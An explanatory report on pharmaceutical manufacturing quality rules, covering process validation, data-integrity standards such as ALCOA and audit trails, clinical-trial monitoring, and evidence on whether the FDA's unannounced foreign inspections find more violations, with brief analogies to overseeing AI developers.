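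For as long as a drug is in production, the manufacturer analyses data from successive batches to look for drift, a practice called continued process verification. If average strength slips from 100% to 98% to 96% over a year, every batch passes, but the trend shows that something is changing. EMA's *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice* calls for a product review every year, even if the factory made none of the product that year.

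Manufacturers long treated three good batches as enough to qualify a process, although the FDA says it never required that number. Three successes in a row are weak evidence by themselves, because a process that spoils one batch in five would produce them about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The FDA therefore expects manufacturers to understand what causes variation and to measure it within and between batches.

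This method depends on repetition. From a single batch, a manufacturer can measure how much the tablets differ from one another, but it can't estimate how much batches differ, so it can't tell whether a second batch is unusual. Anyone trying to validate a large AI training run that the developer carries out only once would face the same difficulty.

The FDA makes an exception for some drugs that factories seldom make, such as those for rare diseases, and for some in short supply. The manufacturer may sell a batch before it has finished qualifying the process, as long as the batch meets all the other rules and the manufacturer watches closely for complaints. The agency expects such sales to be rare.

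Validation also applies only to the process that the manufacturer studied. If the factory buys a new blender or changes a solvent, some of the old evidence may no longer apply. Factories manage such changes through a procedure called change control. Someone must describe the planned change, justify it and explain how the factory will introduce it, and the quality unit must approve it beforehand. A significant change may require new experiments and new qualification batches, and for some changes the company must notify the FDA first. Huahai's valsartan showed that approval does little good if the reviewers don't ask how the change could affect the product.

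### Paperwork, cost and shortages

Critics often complain that GMP turns into paperwork. Staff who spend much of the day signing forms may come to treat a complete form as the aim of the work. ECA Academy's *EMA* (2025) notes that the rules have been getting longer for several years, and that a draft of the EU's new documentation chapter had gone from 9 pages to 17. Page counts are a crude measure, since some of the new text covers technology that was less common when the previous version appeared in 2011. But more procedures don't help if nobody follows them, as GAO's account of the contaminated eye drops shows.

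Regulators accept part of this criticism. FDA guidance warns manufacturers that going through the qualification stage without understanding the process may not assure quality. Since 2002 the agency has promoted a risk-based approach, in which a factory puts the most effort into the steps most likely to harm the product. It also asks managers to create a "quality culture" in which employees report problems promptly. This advice is sensible but hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a press operator attended a training course much more easily than whether the operator would dare to stop the press.

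The other complaint is that a company making a cheap generic needs a quality unit, validated equipment and retained samples, just as the maker of an expensive new drug does, but has much less revenue to pay for them. It may keep using old machinery or stop making the drug. Change control can add to the problem, because a better process may need new validation while the old one is already approved. If only two or three factories make a medicine and one closes for repairs, patients may have to go without.

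The FDA responds that validation protects supply. Many drugs come from a single source, and a poorly controlled process can fail without warning. In May 2022 the agency also issued draft guidance on plans to predict and prevent shortages, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Important Guidance Documents on Drug Risk Management Plans* (2022) summarises. In Europe, recurring shortages were one reason for revising the GMP chapters on quality systems and documentation, according to Efor's *Major Evolutions of EU GMP Chapters 1 and 4*. Regulators there seem to think better quality management will help reduce shortages.

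The FDA's validation guidance says that the rules protect supply but gives no figures, and the effect is hard to measure. Suppose inspectors find mould in a plant that makes injections, and the plant closes for six months. A critic could blame the resulting shortage on regulation, while a regulator could blame the company for letting the mould grow. Deciding between them would require knowing what would have happened if the plant had stayed open. GMP plausibly drives some companies out of the market for cheap generics, but a shortage after a failed inspection does not by itself show that the rules were too strict.

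## What makes a manufacturing or trial record trustworthy?

The yield calculation, the investigation of a failed test and the quality unit's final decision all depend on figures that factory staff recorded. A yield of 99.5% means little if the operator never weighed the blend. Medicines regulators therefore have detailed rules on what a record must contain and who may change it.

### ALCOA

The usual standard for records is ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Many examples of records that fail it come from Form 483s, the lists of possible violations that FDA inspectors give a plant's managers after a visit. *FDA Form 483s From India* (Brennan, 2015) reviewed 50 of them. Most of the observations concerned common lapses in documents and procedures, but some were startling.

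A record is attributable if it shows who did the work. An entry such as "50.02 kg, weighed by A. Novak, checked by L. Brandt" meets this standard. At one Indian site, inspectors found six generic user accounts in the laboratory software. Users of these accounts could delete particle sizes and change sample weights, and nobody could trace the changes to a particular employee.

Legible means people can still read the entry years later, including any figure someone has corrected. An operator who writes down the wrong weight should cross it out with a single line and write the correct weight beside it, with initials and a date. Correction fluid would hide whether the original figure was a writing mistake or a failing result.

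A contemporaneous record is made while the work is being done. For example, an operator writes down a tablet's weight while the tablet is still on the balance. Inspectors at one laboratory watched a microbiologist use a black marker to write over the dates on old culture plates to make it look as if the laboratory had done a test earlier.

The original record is the first one made of the information. A printout from a laboratory balance counts, and so does a verified copy. A notebook entry copied from a scrap of paper does not count if the analyst throws the scrap away, because nobody can then check whether the figure was copied correctly.

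An accurate record states what happened. A technician who measures 89.5% should write 89.5%, even if the minimum is 90%. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) reports that the FDA has sent warning letters citing batch records that described work nobody had done.

An expanded version called ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. *Annex 11*, draft rules on computer systems from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, treats these four as already implicit in ALCOA. A complete file contains failed tests as well as passes. Consistent records agree with one another, but batch records at one plant in Brennan's review showed the same employee making two products by hand at the same time. Staff at another plant wrote their original data in erasable marker on laminated sheets, which is not an enduring record. Records must also be available, but one inspector questioned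 more than five employees about an incident report before a vice president explained that it was at an employee's home.

A false record can have nearly all of these qualities. A technician who invents a tablet's weight can sign the entry legibly, on the spot, in the official batch record, and a reader can't tell from the page that the figure is false. The rules still make lying harder, because the technician has to invent the figure at the time, under his own name, before he knows the other results.

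### Who can change a record

FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity turns these principles into practical controls. Much of it explains binding regulations, though the guidance itself is not binding.

A number is useless without its metadata, the information needed to interpret it. The FDA gives the example of "23", which means nothing without a unit such as milligrams. For a laboratory result, the metadata might include the time of the test, the analyst's user name, the instrument and the identity of the material. The company must keep the metadata with the result so that an inspector can reconstruct what the analyst did.

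A user name identifies an analyst only if nobody else uses it. The FDA therefore doesn't accept shared logins, except for accounts that can view data but not change anything.

The system administrator, who can alter files and settings, should be independent of the people responsible for the records. An analyst with administrator rights could delete a bad result, switch off the audit trail or set the computer's clock back. If someone in another department holds those rights, the analyst needs an accomplice. This separation protects much less against a director who wants the result gone, because the analyst and the administrator both work for the company.

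Paper records need similar controls. The quality unit can issue numbered worksheets and count them when they come back. If an analyst receives sheets 201 to 240 and returns only 39 of them, someone has to find out what was on the missing sheet. Without the numbers, the analyst could throw away a sheet with a failing result and fill in a new one unnoticed. Spoiled forms stay in the file, with a written reason for replacing them.

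The timing of each save also matters. If a laboratory instrument runs 20 samples overnight and the software stores the results only at the end, someone may be able to discard bad results before they are recorded. The FDA expects the software to save data permanently after each step, including interrupted steps. Invalidated results stay in the record too.

### One chromatography run

Laboratories often use high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) to measure how much active ingredient a tablet contains. An analyst dissolves some tablets and puts the solution in a vial. The instrument injects a little of the solution into a stream of liquid, which a pump pushes through a tightly packed tube called a column. Different substances take different times to get through, so a detector at the far end plots a graph, called a chromatogram, with a peak for each substance.

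The area under the drug's peak is proportional to the amount of drug. The analyst also injects a reference solution of known strength. If a tablet with exactly the labelled dose would give a solution of the same concentration as the reference, then

strength as a share of the label = (area of sample peak ÷ area of reference peak) × 100%

With a reference peak of 2,000 units and a sample peak of 1,780, the tablets contain 89% of the labelled dose and fail a 90% minimum.

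The analyst can raise the result without retesting the tablets, because the software measures a peak's area above a baseline that the user can adjust. Lowering the baseline slightly might add 30 units to the sample peak, which would raise the result to 90.5%. Some adjustments are legitimate, for example when two peaks overlap. The FDA therefore wants the audit trail to record the settings used to measure the peak, and the laboratory to keep every version of the result and justify any reprocessing. The FDA also says that most analyses should not regularly need reprocessing.

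The analyst can also keep testing until a result passes. If the batch's true strength is 89% and individual results scatter around it with a standard deviation of one percentage point, one test has about a 16% chance of giving a passing result of 90% or more. Four tests have about a 50% chance of giving at least one pass (1 − 0.84⁴).

The analyst can hide the extra tests by presenting them as preparation. Before a real run, laboratories check that the instrument is working by injecting the reference solution several times and comparing the results. An analyst who wants to preview the tablets' results can inject a solution made from the actual tablets at this stage and call it a trial injection. The audit trail might then contain the following entries, where vials 7, 8 and 9 hold solutions made from different tablets in the same batch.

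| Time | Entry in the audit trail | In the analyst's report? |
|---|---|---|
| 08:45 | Injection of vial 7, named "trial 1": 88.7% | No |
| 09:00 | Injection of vial 8, named "trial 2": user stops the run after six minutes | No |
| 09:10 | Injection of vial 9, named "trial 3": 90.8% | No |
| 09:30–10:20 | Five injections of the reference solution | Yes |
| 10:30 | Injection of vial 9 as the official sample: 90.7% | Yes |
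| 10:50 | User deletes the "trial" results | No |

The report lists six injections and a passing result, but the audit trail lists nine injections. Four of the nine are from the batch under test, and the analyst made three of those four before the instrument check. Vial 9 appears twice, first as a trial and then as the official sample. The interrupted run is also suspicious, because an analyst can watch a peak forming on the screen and stop the run when it looks too small. The FDA expects laboratories to investigate and justify interrupted injections. The audit trail also records the deletion, with a name and a time.

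The FDA's guidance largely rules out the excuse that an analyst ran the trials only to warm up the instrument. A laboratory that uses a real sample for an instrument check should have a written procedure, should already have characterised the sample properly, and should take it from a different batch than the one under test. The laboratory therefore has no routine reason to use tablets from the batch under test in a trial run.

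These entries are useful only if somebody reads them. In the United States, the quality unit must include the audit trail in its review of each batch. A busy laboratory produces too many entries to read them all, so PIC/S's draft would have reviewers concentrate on signs of trouble, such as repeated work, omissions and changes to critical data. The reviewer should not be directly involved in the work.

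### Printouts and original files

A printout of the 10:30 chromatogram would not be an acceptable substitute for the electronic file, even if it were legible, dated, signed and filed.

The FDA distinguishes static records, which are fixed, from dynamic ones, which a user can work with. An inspector who opens the original chromatogram, a dynamic record, can check the settings, enlarge the graph to look for small peaks, and move the baseline back to where it would normally run to see whether the tablets still pass. A printout is static and shows only the final result, at the scale and time range the analyst chose. If the page ends at minute 12, it can't show an impurity that came through at minute 14. The discovery of NDMA in valsartan began with one unexplained peak, which a cropped printout could have left out.

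For some instruments, the printout is the original record. A simple balance may produce only a paper slip, and the factory must then keep the slip or a true copy. Electronic copies of electronic records are also acceptable if they preserve the metadata and still let the user rework the data.

### Comparing trial data with hospital records

A clinical trial has an advantage over a factory because its records usually belong to more than one organisation. When a doctor measures a patient's blood pressure, the reading first goes into a source record (the original record of an observation), such as the hospital's notes. Someone at the trial site then enters it in a form for the sponsor. If the notes say 152 and the form says 132, the drug may look 20 points better than it was in that patient.

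The sponsor sends monitors to check reported data against the source records, which is called source data verification. Monitors must not help run the trial at the site they check. Under EMA's edition of the GCP guideline, they can check a sample of entries, concentrating on the data that matter most to the result, and check more if they find problems. EMA also lists statistical warning signs, such as too little variation in a site's data. Real patients' blood pressures vary a good deal, so a site whose readings barely vary may be making them up.

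The guideline also protects this division of records from the sponsor. The sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data that sites enter, since it could then change them without anyone noticing. It may change a site's entries only if the change is justified and documented, and the investigator (the doctor in charge at the site) has agreed to it in advance. The rules are stricter after unblinding, when staff learn which patients received the drug and which a placebo, because anyone correcting data could then choose the corrections that favour the drug. Changes after unblinding should happen only in exceptional circumstances, with the investigator's authorisation and an entry in the audit trail, and the final report should disclose them.

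Source data verification can show that a sponsor's copy of the data matches the hospital's notes, but the notes themselves may be false. If a doctor invents both, they will match, and a monitor will need evidence from elsewhere, such as central laboratory results or a count of the tablets delivered, used and returned.

The current edition of the guideline, ICH E6(R3), comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators. It replaced a 2016 edition and has applied in the EU since July 2025. The 2016 edition already emphasised data integrity and had guidance on electronic records, according to ACRP's *ICH E6(R2) to ICH E6(R3) Comparison* (2025). The new edition has a separate section on data governance, which covers data from capture to destruction. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, notes that the parts on retaining and destroying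 data were late additions.

Under this section, computer systems should keep every original entry and any later change, and log who has access to what. Nobody should disable an audit trail, or edit one except in rare cases, such as to remove a patient's personal details entered by mistake. The editor has to log and justify the change.

These rules become more important as trials move out of hospitals. A further annex, which applies in the EU from January 2027, covers trials that involve home visits, wearable devices or data reused from ordinary medical care. When a wristband sends heart rates straight to a database, the electronic data are the source record. A monitor has no handwritten note to compare them with and has to rely on the log to know whether anyone has changed them.

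### The revision of Annex 11

In Europe, Annex 11 of the GMP guide covers computer systems in drug factories. Inspectors from EMA and PIC/S have drafted a replacement that is stricter about audit trails than the FDA's guidance in several respects. Under the draft, the system would record the old value, the new value, the user and the time of every change, and prompt the user for a reason. No user could edit the audit trail. Only an administrator with no part in production or testing could switch it off or change the system clock, and the system would record either action. Companies would also have to be able to supply complete electronic copies that an inspector can search and sort.

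The draft appeared on 7 July 2025 alongside a revised chapter on documentation and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence in drug factories, according to ECA Academy's *Annex 11 Draft*. Companies and others had until 7 October to comment. Paris's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending final texts of all three documents to the European Commission. In mid-November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still described Annex 22 as a draft. The existing Annex 11 applies until the Commission publishes a new one.

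### Work outside the logged system

The analyst with the failing tablets could defeat all these controls by using another machine, such as an old chromatograph with its own computer that isn't listed as part of the official laboratory. The analyst tests vials 7, 8 and 9 there, finds the one that passes, and runs it on the official instrument. The official audit trail then shows five injections of the reference solution and one of the sample, with a result of 90.7%. Every entry is attributable, contemporaneous and accurate, and the trail includes everything done on that instrument. Logs of AI training have the same weakness, because they don't record runs on chips outside the logging system.

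Alston & Bird list "unofficial" testing of samples, discarded results and disabled audit trails among the conduct cited in FDA warning letters since 2014. A disabled audit trail leaves a gap that an inspector can ask about, but unofficial testing may leave no trace in the official record.

Unreported tests may leave traces outside the test records. They use up tablets, solvent and reference material, so the laboratory's stocks may run down faster than its reported work can explain. The FDA routinely asks for documents that companies keep for other reasons, such as shipping records, if those documents could help reconstruct what happened. An inspector can also walk through the laboratory and ask what old machines are used for.

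## How do inspections work, and do unannounced ones find more?

American drug plants seldom know the date of a routine FDA inspection in advance. Foreign plants have usually had weeks or months of notice, which is plenty of time to rewrite a logbook or remove an old chromatograph before an inspector can ask what it is for. The FDA has run two trials of unannounced inspections abroad. In 2025, before the second trial had finished, it decided to expand its use of such inspections.

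### How the FDA chooses plants

Before approving a new medicine, the FDA may carry out a preapproval inspection to check that the data in the application are genuine and that the plant can make the product as promised. It can skip this inspection if the plant has already passed one for a similar or more complex product. Once a drug is on sale, the agency carries out routine surveillance inspections, which cover the systems a plant uses for all its products, from incoming materials to laboratory controls. A for-cause inspection follows a specific suspicion, complaint or earlier violation.

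The FDA cannot make a surveillance visit to every plant every year, so it ranks them. According to GAO, the FDA's catalogue held about 4,200 plants for fiscal year 2020, and the FDA had the staff for 1,500 surveillance inspections. It first set aside 450 for plants it had never inspected or had not inspected for five years, which it treats as mandatory because it does not know how risky those plants are. The other 1,050 went to the plants with the highest risk scores, which reflect factors such as a plant's compliance history and the hazards of its products. About 2,700 plants had to wait for another year.

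Under the five-year rule, even a plant with a low risk score should eventually get a visit, but a backlog of overdue plants can delay visits to the riskiest ones. After the FDA stopped most inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 80% of the surveillance inspections it planned for fiscal 2022 were of overdue plants, compared with 30% two years earlier.

### What inspectors may see

Inspectors usually arrive during working hours and ask for the most senior person on site, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA official*. They walk through the production area, watch the work, read procedures and records, and meet the managers at the end of each day to discuss their findings. European inspections can take three to five days and FDA inspections two weeks or longer, according to *The management of good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections*, a 2025 literature review.

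Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets inspectors enter a drug plant at reasonable times and examine anything in it that bears on whether its drugs break the law, including equipment, raw materials, half-finished tablets and records. The section exempts some information, notably financial data, prices, and sales figures other than shipping records. The FDA also expects to copy the records it examines and treats a refusal to allow this as limiting the inspection.

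The rule that a drug counts as adulterated if the company delays, denies or limits an inspection matters most abroad, where American officials cannot force a plant to let them in. Outside the United States, they do not issue their usual notice of inspection except at American military sites (Sweeney 2025, *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*). But if a foreign plant turns them away, the FDA can stop its drugs at the border without proving anything about how the plant made them. The rule covers delay as well as refusal because even an hour may be long enough to destroy records.

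Since 2012 the FDA has also had the power to demand records from a drug plant without visiting it. The agency sent warning letters to two Chinese makers of active ingredients for refusing such requests, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*. During the pandemic it used records requests heavily but made relatively little use of live video tours. GAO does not regard either as a substitute for a routine inspection. Someone reviewing records remotely can find contradictions between documents but can't search the plant for what the company left out.

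### From observations to an import ban

At the end of a visit, inspectors list possible violations on a Form 483. The FDA encourages the company to reply in writing with a plan for putting things right. The agency then places the inspection in one of three classes:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No action indicated | Inspectors found no deficiencies, or only insignificant ones |
| Voluntary action indicated | They found deficiencies, but the FDA leaves the company to correct them |
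| Official action indicated | They found deficiencies serious enough to warrant regulatory action |

In fiscal years 2018 to 2020, FDA inspectors found deficiencies in 1,502 of 2,286 foreign inspections, or about two-thirds. The FDA put 244 of these, about one in nine of all foreign inspections, in the most serious class.

The inspector only recommends a class, and reviewers at the agency can change it. Over the same three years, inspectors recommended "official action indicated" after 336 routine or for-cause inspections abroad, and reviewers downgraded 137 of those recommendations (41%). They did so most often because the company had corrected the problem or promised adequate corrections. In other cases they saw too little evidence that the problem affected drugs for the American market or endangered patients. Rewarding companies for fixing problems makes sense, but reviewers who accept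 a promise are relying on another document written by the company. The final class depends partly on how well the company responded, so it is an imperfect measure of what inspectors found.

If the FDA does act, it often begins with a warning letter listing the violations and threatening further measures if the company does not correct them promptly. It can place a foreign plant on import alert, notifying border staff that they have grounds to detain its products. Inside the United States, it can ask a court to order a seizure or stop production. A serious classification can also delay approval of a company's new drugs, according to IBEF, an Indian trade-promotion body. Losing access to the American market is likely to cost a plant built to supply it far more than a fine.

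### Coverage and staffing

The FDA carried out 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal 2023. GAO counts 4,743 plants subject to inspection in January 2024. At that pace, the FDA would inspect the average plant about once every four and a half years. Routine inspections are less frequent, because the 1,065 also include preapproval and for-cause inspections.

| Location | Plants, January 2024 | Inspections, fiscal 2019 | Inspections, fiscal 2023 | Inspections per 100 plants, 2023 |
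|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,980 | 694 | 444 | 22 |
| India | 592 | 305 | 212 | 36 |
| China | 487 | 167 | 90 | 18 |
| Other countries | 1,684 | 505 | 319 | 19 |
| Total | 4,743 | 1,671 | 1,065 | 22 |

Other regulators fill part of the gap. In fiscal 2023 the FDA accepted almost 200 reports from European authorities on plants in their own countries instead of visiting those plants itself. The FDA's coverage abroad used to be much worse. GAO found that in 2010 the FDA had no record of ever inspecting 64% of the foreign plants in its catalogue. By 2016 that share had fallen to 33%.

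The FDA attributes the fall in inspections since 2019 partly to a shortage of inspectors. Between October 2021 and June 2024, it hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 positions and lost 105. Most of those who left took other jobs within the agency, often for the same pay and less travel. Officials described one inspector who left home on a Thursday and traveled for 41 hours to reach a plant in China by Monday. New recruits typically need two or three years of experience before they can inspect a foreign plant alone, and in mid-2024 more than a third of the pool lacked that experience. Seven of the nine inspector posts in the FDA's China office were vacant. The agency had 210 drug inspectors in October 2025, according to Sweeney, and by March 2026 it was planning to add about 45.

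The shortage affects the quality of inspections as well as their number. A foreign trip usually lasts three weeks and covers several plants. Eight of the 12 specialist foreign inspectors GAO interviewed said they had little flexibility to stay longer at a plant. An inspector who finds a suspicious logbook on the last afternoon may not have time to investigate it.

### Why notice might matter

The FDA has practical reasons for giving foreign plants notice of inspections. Inspectors need visas, transport and sometimes translators, and a wasted trip is expensive. Notice also helps ensure that the right people and records are available. According to *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, the FDA also normally gives notice of routine clinical-trial inspections, but not of for-cause ones.

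A well-run plant follows the rules every day, so advance notice of an inspection should make little difference there. A careless plant can use the time to clean up and finish overdue paperwork, but it may struggle to hide a badly designed process or a leaking roof. A dishonest plant can use the time to forge missing records. So if surprise helps at all, it should help most against deception. That is also why it is relevant to anyone considering surprise visits to AI developers.

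### The first India pilot

In January 2014 the FDA cut its notice for inspections in India to one business day or less. Altaf Lal, who ran its India office, had concluded that plants were using months of notice to stage their inspections. The journalist Eban (2019) describes how the agency also stopped letting companies arrange travel for inspectors, because hotel staff had been passing on the inspectors' itineraries. Before the first visit, officials feared that the date had leaked, so they moved it from Monday to Sunday. The inspectors found dozens of workers backdating forms to prepare for the next day.

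Eban reports that the rate of inspections ending in "official action indicated", the most serious class, rose by almost 60% under the pilot. She gives neither the starting rate nor the number of inspections, and without them readers can't judge whether the rise was due to chance. Suppose the rate rose by 60%, from 10 of 100 inspections before the pilot to 16 of 100 during it. If notice made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap of that size about one time in five. With the same rates and 1,000 inspections in each group, such a gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The FDA made 207 drug inspections in India in fiscal 2016, so the true numbers were probably closer to the smaller example.

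Other figures fit the claim loosely. IBEF reports that 26% of inspections in India received the most serious classification in 2014, during the pilot. A tally on FDA Law Blog implies a rate of 10% (18 of 176 inspections) in 2016, after the pilot had ended. Surprise visits could explain the difference, but so could improvements at plants after a wave of sanctions, or a change in which plants the FDA chose to visit. In the same tally, the Indian rate rose to 16% in 2017 and fell to 6% in 2018 with no comparable change in advance notice, so other factors clearly affect it a good deal.

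The FDA ended the pilot in the summer of 2015. Eban writes that the agency gave no explanation, and suggests that political pressure to approve more cheap generics played a part. Officials later told GAO that the pilot lacked a sufficient protocol and evaluation criteria, and that they wanted to analyse the data before going further. Those flaws make it hard to say how much the pilot achieved. The agency did keep one part of the pilot, which was to arrange inspectors' travel without involving the companies.

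The inspectors' observations that Sunday are better evidence than the percentage. An announced inspection would very likely have found a complete set of forms. The visit shows that a plant could prepare false records for an inspection it expected, and that arriving a day early was enough to expose them, though a single visit can't show how common the practice was.

### The second pilot

The FDA began a more careful trial of unannounced inspections in India and China in March 2022. It counts an inspection as unannounced if the plant gets 72 hours' notice or less, and as announced if the plant gets at least eight weeks' notice. It plans about 250 inspections of each kind across the two countries, and will compare the violations found, the costs and the practical difficulties. By May 2024 it had begun 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced.

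A trial of this size could detect a large effect but might miss a moderate one. According to IBEF, 13% of inspections in India in 2023 fell in the most serious class. At that rate, 250 announced inspections would produce about 32 such results. If surprise raised the rate by 60%, as Eban's figure suggests, 250 unannounced inspections would produce about 52. By the usual statistical standard, the trial would have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting even that difference. Counting individual violations, as the FDA also intends to do, should provide more data for detecting a difference.

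The design has other weaknesses. For safety, the FDA sends two inspectors on each unannounced visit in the pilot, while in the past most inspectors worked alone. Two people may find more than one whether or not the plant expects them. Seventy-two hours' notice also gives a company time to forge documents. "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building," one inspector told Eban. Some plants in the pilot get less than an hour's notice, but if many get three days, the results could understate how much a truly unannounced inspection would find.

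In April 2023, the FDA completed an internal evaluation of the first phase in India. The findings GAO describes are mostly practical. Twice, inspectors arrived to find another country's regulator already there. One plant had gone out of business, and another, already on import alert, said it was not ready for an inspection. In the last two cases, the inspectors went to a different plant the next day.

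Sweeney described the trial as about 61% complete in October 2025, with its evaluation still in progress, and Eglovitch reported about 62% in March 2026. Neither compared the results of announced and unannounced inspections, so four years after the trial began, its main question had no public answer.

### The expansion of 2025 and 2026

On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign makers of food, medicines and other medical products. The day before, President Trump had signed an executive order to promote domestic drug production (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*). The agency presented the change mainly as fairness to American manufacturers, who already faced surprise visits. It also promised clearer rules for inspectors on refusing lodging and transport from the companies they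 inspect.

The shares have since changed a great deal. *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* (Miller and Zeta, 2026), by two senior FDA officials, gives percentages and totals for the agency's offices in India and China. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Office and fiscal year | Inspections | Share unannounced | Unannounced (approx.) | Announced (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
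| India, 2025 | 139 | 47% | 65 | 74 |
| India, 2026 to date | 76 | 87% | 66 | 10 |
| China, 2025 | 192 | 19% | 36 | 156 |
| China, 2026 to date | 114 | 61% | 70 | 44 |

Unannounced inspections in China did increase, with nearly twice as many in part of 2026 as in all of 2025. In India, the number had barely changed when Miller and Zeta wrote, and the share rose because the office made far fewer announced visits. The 2026 figures do not cover a full year, and RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that the number of unannounced drug inspections in the two countries was higher than the year before. Still, anyone who read only the percentages for India would overestimate how much more often inspectors were arriving unannounced.

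The expansion may also make the trial harder to finish. The FDA needs announced inspections for comparison. If it now announces only a few visits in India, it may reserve those for unusual plants. Any difference between the announced and unannounced groups would then partly reflect differences between the plants.

### Comparing foreign and domestic results

In a May 2025 announcement, the FDA reported that foreign companies had serious deficiencies "more than twice as often" as domestic ones, despite having advance warning. The figure compares foreign inspections with domestic ones, so it does not show that unannounced inspections find more, and the inspections with notice actually found more problems.

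The statistic also does not match GAO's results for drugs. In fiscal years 2018 to 2020, 244 of 2,286 foreign drug inspections (10.7%) ended in the most serious class, compared with 203 of 1,812 domestic ones (11.2%). Both sources may be right, because the FDA's announcement covered about 15,000 inspections a year across all the products it regulates, including food and medical devices, and did not say which years it had used. But GAO's figures do not show that foreign drug plants as a whole did twice as badly, although they do show higher rates of serious findings in India and China than in the United States.

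GAO's rates may be nearly equal because foreign plants are about as good as American ones and notice makes little difference. Or foreign plants may be worse but use the notice to hide enough problems to look equal. Nobody can tell which from these totals, because nearly all the foreign plants had notice and almost none of the American ones did.

### Which plants get a surprise visit

Comparing announced and unannounced inspections within one country would avoid that problem, but only if the FDA sent both kinds to similar plants, which it has not always done. Pink Sheet's *HHS OIG* reports that the agency used to treat a poor inspection history as one criterion for an unannounced visit abroad, but later dropped that criterion.

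Unannounced inspections can produce serious findings more often than announced ones even when surprise has no effect, if a larger share of them are at plants with poor records. Suppose an inspection has a 25% chance of a serious finding at a plant with a poor record and a 5% chance at any other plant, with or without notice. If plants with poor records receive 80% of the unannounced inspections and 20% of the announced ones, 21% of unannounced inspections will produce serious findings, compared with 9% of announced ones.

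During the pandemic, from July 2020, the FDA announced all its inspections, domestic as well as foreign. The rate of serious findings rose from 13% in fiscal 2019 to 30% in fiscal 2021, though it should have fallen if notice had been the main influence on results. The number of serious findings did not rise, because the FDA made less than a quarter as many inspections. It concentrated on the plants that worried it most. Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, and her colleagues found that inspected plants were nearly twice as likely as uninspected ones to have a history of objectionable conditions, as reported by Eglovitch (2023) in *FDA’s lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*.

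A fair test would randomly choose which plants due for inspection get notice and send equally experienced teams to both groups. The current pilot is closer to that than anything before it, but it still differs in team size.

### Differences between inspectors

Results also depend on who carries out the inspection. In 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported that some FDA inspectors working in India and China found problems on almost every visit, while others hardly ever did. This comparison can mislead if the stricter inspectors inspect the worse plants.

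In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson analysed more than 14,000 FDA inspections of about 3,700 drug plants, carried out by more than 700 inspectors over 14 years. After adjusting for differences between the plants, they found that some inspectors were 30% more likely than the median inspector to impose some kind of sanction, and others 20% less likely. Inspectors' training and how often they carried out inspections explained part of the variation. The data are old, but the FDA still has reason to take the result seriously, because about 63% of its drug inspectors had been there for less than five years as of May 2024.

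An inspector's familiarity with a plant may matter too. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) found that FDA inspection results reliably predicted later recalls of medical devices, but less reliably when the same inspector returned to a plant. Perhaps returning inspectors stop noticing problems or come to trust the plant's managers. The study used data on 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls, and estimated that rotating inspectors could prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or 20% of the total, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). That estimate assumes that a new inspector would find the problems in time for the company to correct them.

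This variation makes it harder to judge whether surprise visits find more problems. GAO reports that the FDA expected its specialist foreign inspectors to carry out most of the unannounced inspections in the current pilot. If these inspectors are better at finding problems, their skill could be mistaken for an effect of surprise.

### Do inspections make medicines better?

Even if surprise visits find more violations, patients benefit only if inspections lead to better medicines. The device study is encouraging because it suggests that inspectors pay attention to things that matter. But inspections can predict recalls without preventing them, since an inspector might correctly identify a bad plant that then fails to improve.

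Using inspections from 2012 to 2022, Cuddy and colleagues found that the longer a plant had gone without an inspection, the less well it followed the rules. This is consistent with the prospect of a visit keeping managers careful. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide because the FDA chooses when to visit, and because the study measured quality by the result of the next inspection, not by the drugs themselves.

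Another study addresses the complaint that strict inspections cause shortages. GAO found in 2016 that plants with bad inspection results were more likely to have shortages afterwards. But a badly run plant is likely to fail its inspection and to have trouble keeping up production, so the inspection may not be to blame. Gies Business' *Study* (2025) describes how Iris Wang, Gopesh Anand and colleagues used about 20 years of inspection data to try to separate the effect of inspections from the effect of bad management. They used instrumental variables, a method that requires finding something that influences the inspection result but has no other connection with shortages.

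They found the opposite of what GAO had reported. In the 12 months after an inspection, plants in the "voluntary action" class were 77% less likely to have a shortage, and those in the "official action" class were 96% less likely. Wang's explanation is that a bad result makes a company repair processes that would otherwise have failed. A reduction is plausible, especially since an FDA task force attributed 62% of the shortages between 2013 and 2017 to quality problems. But 96% is remarkably large, and the estimate depends on the instrument having no other link to shortages. The study gives some reason to doubt that tough findings reduce supply, but it does not measure whether the drugs improved.

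All 323 products that the FDA tested in its own laboratories passed, even though about one drug inspection in ten was ending in the most serious class at around the same time. Suppose a tenth of products came from plants with serious deficiencies, and a tenth of those products would fail a standard test. Then 1% of all products would fail, and a random sample of 323 would have only a 4% chance of containing no failures (0.99³²³). If the FDA's sample was representative, most drugs from badly run plants must pass the standard tests.

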